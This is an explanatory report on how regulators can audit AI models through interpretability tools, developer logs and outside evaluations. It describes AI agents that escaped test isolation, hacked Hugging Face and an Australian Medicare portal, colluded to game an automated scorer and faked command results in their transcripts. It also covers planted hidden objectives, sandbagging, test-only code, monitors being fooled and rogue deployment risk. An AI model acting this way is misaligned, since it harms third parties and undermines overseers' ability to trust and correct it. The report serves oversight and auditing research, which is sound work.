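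Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour either with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The auditing agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

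With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. All three use a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as the opening words of an answer for the audited model to continue, and none of them examines the audited model's internals.

Tools that use the model's internals helped less, and only on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was almost 4 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Overall, steering models towards honesty cut success to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

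Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance, it succeeded in 8 of 16. But with each of two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. On the model that wrote code only for the test cases, the sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have understood the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents may get better at using such tools. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from another 2026 study, in which tools that describe activations in words gave auditing agents no clear gain.

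All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. That was the more common mistake in the UK game.

### Internal access or training data?

None of these games cleanly separates the value of internal access from the value of training data. In the UK game, the auditors had the weights but not the training data. Their most effective method was retraining the model, which requires modifying the weights but not interpreting them. In AuditBench, the agent did best with tools that require neither weights nor training data.

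Some of the successful methods worked by recovering information about the training data. One AuditBench model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training examples. The agent investigated and found the favouritism, which no internal tool had helped it find. Anyone who could search the training conversations would presumably have noticed the pattern quickly.

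That would still be an unfair test of how useful training data is, because for half of the AuditBench models the data includes tens of thousands of documents describing the planted behaviour. A developer whose model acquired an objective by accident would have no such documents to hand over. The games therefore provide stronger evidence for letting evaluators retrain a model than for any particular way of reading its activations, though the evidence for retraining comes mostly from one game.

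### A good probe and a million transcripts

A tool can do well in tests and still be wrong about most of what it flags in use. Suppose a developer applies a probe to a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 95 percent of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones, which is similar to the performance of the probes Seth and Sankarapu cite. It would then flag 95 deceptive transcripts and about 10,000 honest ones.

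| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94 percent, are correct. The developer could truthfully say that its probe detects 95 percent of deception, but a regulator who treated each flag as proof would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time.

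The probe is still useful for deciding which transcripts to read. A flagged transcript is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as one chosen at random. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged transcripts would take about 840 hours, which a large company could manage. Reviewing a million transcripts would take more than 80,000 hours.

This problem arises because deception is rare in the example. If half the transcripts in a test set were deceptive, 99 percent of the same probe's flags would be right. A developer that reports results from such a set should therefore also estimate how often the flags would be right in its real traffic.

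The probe would have to flag only 0.01 percent of honest transcripts for about half its flags in the million transcripts to be right. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would require testing the probe on about 30,000 transcripts known to be honest and getting no false flags.

### Ten out of ten

A regulator also needs to know what it means when a tool finds nothing. Suppose a developer tests its tool on ten models with planted objectives and the tool finds all ten. If the true detection rate is d, the chance of this result is d^10. The 95 percent lower bound is the value of d at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

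d = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

A tool that misses a quarter of hidden objectives could therefore still plausibly get ten out of ten.

Now suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and the tool finds nothing. Assume the tool never raises a false alarm, so a model without a hidden objective always gets a clean result. Using the lower bound, the chance that the model has an objective the tool missed is

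(0.10 × 0.26) / (0.10 × 0.26 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2.8 percent

The clean result reduces the regulator's estimate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, which may still be too high for a model that could cause a catastrophe. If the tool had found 59 of 59 planted objectives, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 95 percent and the remaining chance would be about 0.5 percent. If it detected only 22 percent of objectives, roughly the average success rate on the hardest group of AuditBench models, a clean result would leave a chance of about 8 percent.

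### Why the measured rate may not apply

These calculations assume that a tool finds natural objectives as often as planted ones, but researchers have reasons to think the rate could be higher or lower. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours with brief, narrow training, which may leave concentrated traces that are easier to find than those of an objective that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team directly trained models to underperform, so the models had no need to reason in writing about doing so. A model that did might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to resist the auditors.

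In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest of the four groups of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours and differed only in how they were trained. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble most, so a detection rate from one group is weak evidence of how often the tools would catch natural misalignment, and the error could be large.

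A tool may also stop working when the developer updates the model. Cedar and Oak were both modified versions of the same public model, Llama 3.3 70B, yet the same procedure produced a useful probe for Cedar and a useless one for Oak. Barez and colleagues recommend that regulators re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever a developer fine-tunes the model. They also warn that these tools can fail without an error message, as when a steering direction loses its effect.

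Suppose the payment agent's deception scores are lower in October's version than in September's. The agent may have become more honest, or September's probe may no longer work. The developer could instruct the new version to deceive and check whether the scores rise, as the blue team did with underperformance. If they don't, the low scores are not evidence of honesty. If they do, the probe still detects instructed deception, but it may miss deception that the model was not told to carry out.

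If training rewards a model for avoiding a tool's warnings, the model may learn to avoid them while keeping the behaviour the tool was meant to detect, so the tool is no longer an independent check.

### Accurate signals that did not correct errors

Developers often want to use a model's internal signals to correct its mistakes, which is harder than detecting them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, which means picking out patients who need urgent attention. They gave Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 400 patient cases, of which 144 involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers identified 65 of the hazards, but a probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

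The researchers then tried to make the model act on this information. Their best method was to steer the model's activations in the direction that distinguished hazards it had caught from hazards it had missed. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. They also found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed no outcomes. On a second model, whose design lets people adjust its internal concepts, adjusting the concepts related to hazards worked no better than adjusting random ones.

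The gap between what the model represented and what it wrote is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Basu and colleagues scored the answers by looking for keywords, which missed some sensible advice. Under a better scoring method, the share of hazards counted as identified by Qwen rose from 45 to 73 percent. The probe's score may also be inflated. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in a set of 200 cases written by a doctor, and only 12 were in a set of 200 real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished the two sets would have an AUROC of about 0.83. If the probe partly relied on this difference, the model may have represented hazards less clearly than the score of 0.982 suggests, which would make the failure of the corrections less surprising.

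The study shows that developers can't treat an accurate probe as evidence that they could fix the problem it detects. The study covers only two small models and one task, so such corrections may still be possible.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review, though they didn't test this. Flagging demands less of the probe's signal, which only has to be accurate and doesn't have to control what the model does. Even if nobody knows how to make the payment agent honest, its developer could hold back any code change that a probe flags until an engineer has read it, though the developer would then have to deal with false alarms.

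### Automated hypotheses and validated findings

Much interpretability work now relies on AI models to name features, read transcripts and write up conclusions. Barez and colleagues consider an automated hypothesis weak evidence and want regulators to distinguish it from a validated finding, which has passed a human or causal check.

In the UK game, an AI agent that analysed transcripts reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, one of the harmless models, partly because it found Baobab's score of 49.9 percent suspiciously close to half. A regulator who received only the agent's report would have seen specific examples and confident reasoning in support of a wrong conclusion.

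Automation can also repeat one mistake many times, because the same model may misinterpret every feature of a certain kind. Barez and colleagues propose that experts review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5 percent, without knowing which ones the automated checks flagged. They also suggest repeating the analysis with a different AI model and planting misleading features to see whether the system is fooled.

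Human review is not always a strong check, however. The blue team was most suspicious of Yew, a padded copy of the small model it was using as its harmless reference. The team expected Yew to be more capable, so it interpreted ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Causal tests such as activation patching are less vulnerable to such expectations, but even a careful explanation can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe one group's 2023 explanation of how small networks had learned a family of mathematical operations. A second group showed in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

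### What a regulator should ask for

Barez and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues both offer checklists for interpretability research. Together with the results of the games, they suggest that a regulator should ask for the following with any interpretability result:

- **The exact claim and what the analysis covered.** "We found no deception among the 1,000 features we examined" is a claim a regulator can assess. "The model has no deception features" is not.
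- **The number of planted objectives the tool found and missed.** The planted models should come from several training methods, and the people using the tool should not know the answers.
- **The number of false alarms on harmless models.** Some of these models should have odd habits, as Baobab and Maple did. For a monitor, the developer should also estimate what share of flags would be right in real use.
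- **A comparison with simpler methods.** These include prompting, fine-tuning and random directions in the activations. For a probe, the developer should also train one on randomly assigned labels, since a probe that does nearly as well on those may not have learned the property at all.
- **Repeated runs, including the failures.** A result that appears with only one random starting point or one wording of the prompt is weak.
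- **The model version, and a new test on the released one.** The developer should show that the tool still responds to known examples after the last round of training.
- **Whether training used the tool or its signals.** If it did, the developer needs a second tool that it kept out of training.
- **The status of each conclusion.** The developer should mark which statements are automated hypotheses, and say who or what checked the others.
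- **Evidence that the proposed response works.** A developer that plans to correct the model should show how many errors the correction fixes and how many it causes. One that plans to flag cases should show that it has enough people to review them.

A developer may not be able to supply all of this at first. It should start with the counts of planted objectives found, planted objectives missed, and false alarms, because without them a regulator can't tell how much a flag or a clean result should change its estimate of the risk.

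## Using activity logs and monitoring records

Interpretability tools can help explain why a model behaves as it does, but a regulator will often want to know what the model has already done, and the evidence for that is in the developer's logs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during training or testing. The dates of these discoveries roughly indicate how closely developers read their own logs.

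### What the logs contain

A transcript is the most detailed record of a run, but other systems also record parts of it. Suppose the payment agent downloads a software package, rewrites a test and reports success. The server that supplied the package logs the download, and the company's network and login records show which machine connected to that server and with whose credentials. Another database holds the flags that monitors raised and the decisions staff made about them. To interpret these records, an investigator also needs to know the model version, its instructions and which safeguards were active.

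Because these records overlap, an investigator can check one against another. If a fault deletes the download command from the transcript, the package server should still have a record of the download.

OpenAI describes its current monitoring procedure in a technical report on its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Monitors examine the agents' reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI introduced much of this procedure after the breach.

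### How a developer can miss an event

The breach began during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit specified flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. In July 2026, many of them began leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages. Some used the same server to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face.

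A developer can miss an event because nobody logged it, no monitor covered it, a monitor covered it but didn't flag it, or the person who saw the flag didn't understand it. The Hugging Face case includes examples of all four.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that most of the transcripts they examined were missing a small amount of the agents' activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and wiped recent events from the record. The transcripts also didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order in which more than a thousand agents had acted.

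Coverage was a larger problem. OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning for some time, but it had concentrated on staff using agents for coding, not on research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, though a model that wrote less would leave less evidence for a monitor to detect. OpenAI also made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. A regulator could ask the company to run the monitor on the stored transcripts, mixed with several thousand ordinary ones, and report both correct detections and false alarms.

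Even a monitor that covers the right transcripts may not flag them. During the incident, some agents learned to fake the results of commands in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for these faked results. It found 96 affected transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, but missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. Outside stress tests have also found weaknesses in developers' monitors.

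Failures to understand the agents' activity may have harmed OpenAI the most. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. By 8 July, agents had set up a new one and were back on the internet.

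OpenAI staff therefore encountered relevant evidence at least three times in the six weeks before the breach. If a regulator had asked in early July whether OpenAI logged its agents' activity and investigated security alerts, the company could truthfully have answered yes.

### When developers found out

The table gives the main dates for the OpenAI incidents and for Anthropic's test breaches.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
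|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | During tests dating back to April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |

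Hugging Face had cut off the intruders by 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents inside its systems. The investigation found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. That was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

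OpenAI made the connection partly because its agents had also attacked OpenAI and partly because Hugging Face had kept good records of its own. If the agents had chosen a victim that never noticed, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make it.

On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI discovered this only because it reviewed its logs after the Hugging Face breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out documents that a minister released to parliament, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. It therefore took up to 55 days to find the Medicare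 incident and at least another 29 to report it.

Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another nine days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

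On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incident reports. None appeared to cover Medicare, so readers could not tell from them that OpenAI had known for at least a month about a break-in at a government website. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties. There is good reason to keep a flaw quiet until its owner has fixed it, and an Australian official also planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement.

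Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's breaches occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April, so some may have been about three months old when the public learned of them. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Hugging Face attack prompted other developers to search their old logs.

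The date when a developer "knew" also depends on whose knowledge counts. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. According to Satter of Reuters, OpenAI responded that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. To check a discovery date, a regulator would need the alerts, the responders' notes and the staff messages about them, because transcripts show what the agents did but not when anyone at the company learned of it.

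### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine its records of the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their investigation is a good test of what a competent outsider can learn from a developer's logs.

They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the raw chain of thought from one agent's run. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run new tests on the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

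From these records, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks impossible to complete as instructed, and they cooperated to find a general way of fooling the automated scorer. The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's side of the connection.

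The investigators' understanding depended heavily on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can help explain how the attack worked, but they can't show how typical the attackers were. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from the two models and the relevant dates that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the records, was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

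To estimate how much of the agents' activity on the board was still missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the board's messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the activity. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It couldn't detect messages missing from the board itself. Agents could have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had regained administrator control of the server a day earlier. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the copied records, but they can't rule it out.

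Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were only 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and 130,000 hours for all of them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

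GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have. In a post archived by The Code, one investigator wrote that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from its AI tools, but that such investigations seem likely to get harder. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems may cover up evidence.

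OpenAI's report, published the same day, differs from the investigators' account in two places. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If they are right, hiding the answers more carefully would do little to prevent a similar attack. Hundreds of agents took part, so both motives may have been present.

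OpenAI also states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate command records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though every case they found was a small, obvious test. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one Wijk and colleagues received. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI produces each record to tell whether this is the case.

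OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. So the account of the missed warnings in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI alone.

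OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the raw reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no fee, but they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

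According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would include determining which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes.

### Finding ten transcripts in a million

Wijk and colleagues knew which incident they were looking for. An auditor who wants to know whether there have been any incidents at all has a harder job. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, of which 10 show an agent breaking into an outside system, and the auditor reads 5,000 chosen at random. Each of the 10 has a 0.5 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

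1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 ≈ 4.9 percent

At five minutes per transcript, the check would take the auditor about 420 hours and have a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one instance of it, the auditor would have to read about 259,000 transcripts, which would take more than 21,000 hours.

A search tool can greatly improve these odds. Suppose a search for connections to outside systems returns 2,000 transcripts, including 8 of the 10. If the auditor reads 500 of these at random, which takes 42 hours, the chance of finding at least one of the 8 is about 90 percent. The developer's flags can help in the same way, particularly if the auditor also sees the ones that staff dismissed. The alert of 27 June, for example, would have led an auditor to the message board two weeks before the breach.

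An auditor who starts from the developer's flags will tend to miss whatever the monitor misses. Searches designed by the developer will likewise tend to miss misbehaviour the developer hasn't thought of. Auditors therefore need to write their own searches, run them on the full set of logs, and review random samples of unflagged transcripts. If a random sample of 5,000 unflagged transcripts contains no incidents, the incident rate among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as about 600 in a million (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence).

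A random sample is much more likely to catch a problem if it is drawn from the kind of work where the problem occurred. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands that took the test. If the total was 50,000, a random sample of 200 transcripts from that test would have had about a 99 percent chance of including at least one from an agent that used the board. Auditors should therefore sample each kind of work separately and take extra samples from tests that switch off safeguards. Sampling this way wouldn't have helped much with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs.

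Auditors may also depend on a developer for the tools they use to read the logs. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them a version without its cybersecurity filters. Auditors can avoid this dependence by using an open model, although it may be less capable than the models whose transcripts it has to interpret. They would still need a separate kind of proof that the developer handed over complete and unaltered logs, because no search tool can establish that.

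### What the records made possible

Despite these gaps, the logs supported a far more detailed account of the Hugging Face breach than any test of the models could have. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face used its own records to recover about 17,600 actions the intruders took between 9 and 13 July. Outsiders could also check OpenAI's records against Hugging Face's. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts show them losing it at that time.

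OpenAI used older logs to look for the origins of the behaviour. It found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the main model, unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, increased sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. This is strong evidence about where the behaviour came from, but outsiders haven't checked it because training was beyond the investigators' remit.

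Developers can do this kind of work only if they still have the logs. The European Union's data protection law lets them keep personal data from customers' conversations only as long as they need it, and some business customers arrange for a developer to keep no record of their requests. An auditor may therefore have much better records of a model's internal tests than of its use by the public.

Logs of training and testing usually contain less personal data, but they can still be sensitive. If an agent has broken into another company, its transcripts may contain that company's passwords and private code, which an auditor would see if the developer shared the transcripts. The developer can remove this information first, but the auditor then has to trust that the developer removed nothing else.

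Deleting logs early would reduce these risks but would also prevent some later discoveries. If OpenAI had kept its training and testing logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the record of the Medicare breach on 18 July, two days before it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave it a reason to search the logs.

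## What access independent evaluators get today

OpenAI voluntarily let investigators read its records of the Hugging Face breach, and it chose which weeks they could study. In most independent evaluations in 2026, the developer likewise agreed to give outsiders access, and the two sides negotiated what the outsiders could see, how long they had access and what they could publish. These terms varied a lot, so a regulator can't judge what an evaluation is worth without knowing them.

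### Testing a model before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about critical safety capabilities or add evidence for them. Outside assessments usually take place shortly before a model's release. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, is a well-documented example.

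METR received the final model and a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards. It used both through an API, the interface customers' software uses to query a model. It could read the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its coding tools and updated answers to a questionnaire about its key safety claims. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is black-box access plus the written reasoning and a little outside-the-box information.

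METR used this access to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by hiding an exploit in an interim submission to learn about the task's secret tests. Counting those runs as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. More access might not have helped much, because METR could already see the cheating and had to decide how to score it.

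METR didn't focus on whether the model's aims matched its developer's intentions, but it was somewhat reassured by incidents OpenAI had shared in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour. Because OpenAI had caught these, METR thought the company would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It said a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

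This reassurance depended on OpenAI monitoring the right activity. Fifteen days after METR published its evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a kind of test that the company's reasoning monitors mostly didn't cover. METR had little chance of finding that gap through an API and a questionnaire unless OpenAI pointed it out.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

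Anthropic's terms for METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 were similar in some ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. The evaluation covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its alignment (whether it follows its intended goals and limits).

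An evaluator can also decline to give a formal assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of new models, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, and Apollo examined a version of it but declined to formally assess it. A regulator who saw only that Apollo had tested both models might wrongly assume both had passed.

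### Four developers in one report

Tests tied to a release can miss models that a developer uses only internally. METR tried to cover these models in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

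METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

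METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, an improvement on the terms for some earlier evaluations. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies had other protections. A company could leave the exercise without METR telling the public, provided it had not yet approved the release of any of its information. If a fifth developer had joined, read a critical private report and withdrawn, the public report would look the same as if that developer had never taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this explicitly only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

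METR needs good relationships with these companies to do its work, and it acknowledges that this affected the report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions. A regulator could reasonably rely on the report for a general picture of the risk, but not to decide which of the four developers was the most careless.

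METR also reviews risk assessments that developers write themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions one such review, of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. In November, METR published a further assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings raised concerns about how close companies were to having AI build its own successors, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. Anthropic's cooperation was voluntary, but the assessment gave outsiders information they could use to argue for binding rules.

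### Weeks inside a developer

An evaluator with only API access can test a model but not the software around it, including the monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders test their monitors.

A METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, on a project that an Anthropic employee had proposed separately from the *Frontier Risk Report*. The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned these attacks in private notes. If the monitors had been able to read the notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. This argument would be weaker for a model that writes down little of its reasoning, as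 OpenAI later found with GPT-6 Astra.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

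OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. The pilot gave evaluators much deeper access than the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the public learned less about how far OpenAI had shaped the published account. METR and Redwood both said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

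### The promise of "employee-like" access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all developers of the most capable models to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* quotes his proposal that they have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the developer follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess the alignment of its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

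Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. But it says that many details are still undecided and that no standards exist for what information evaluators should receive or how they should report it.

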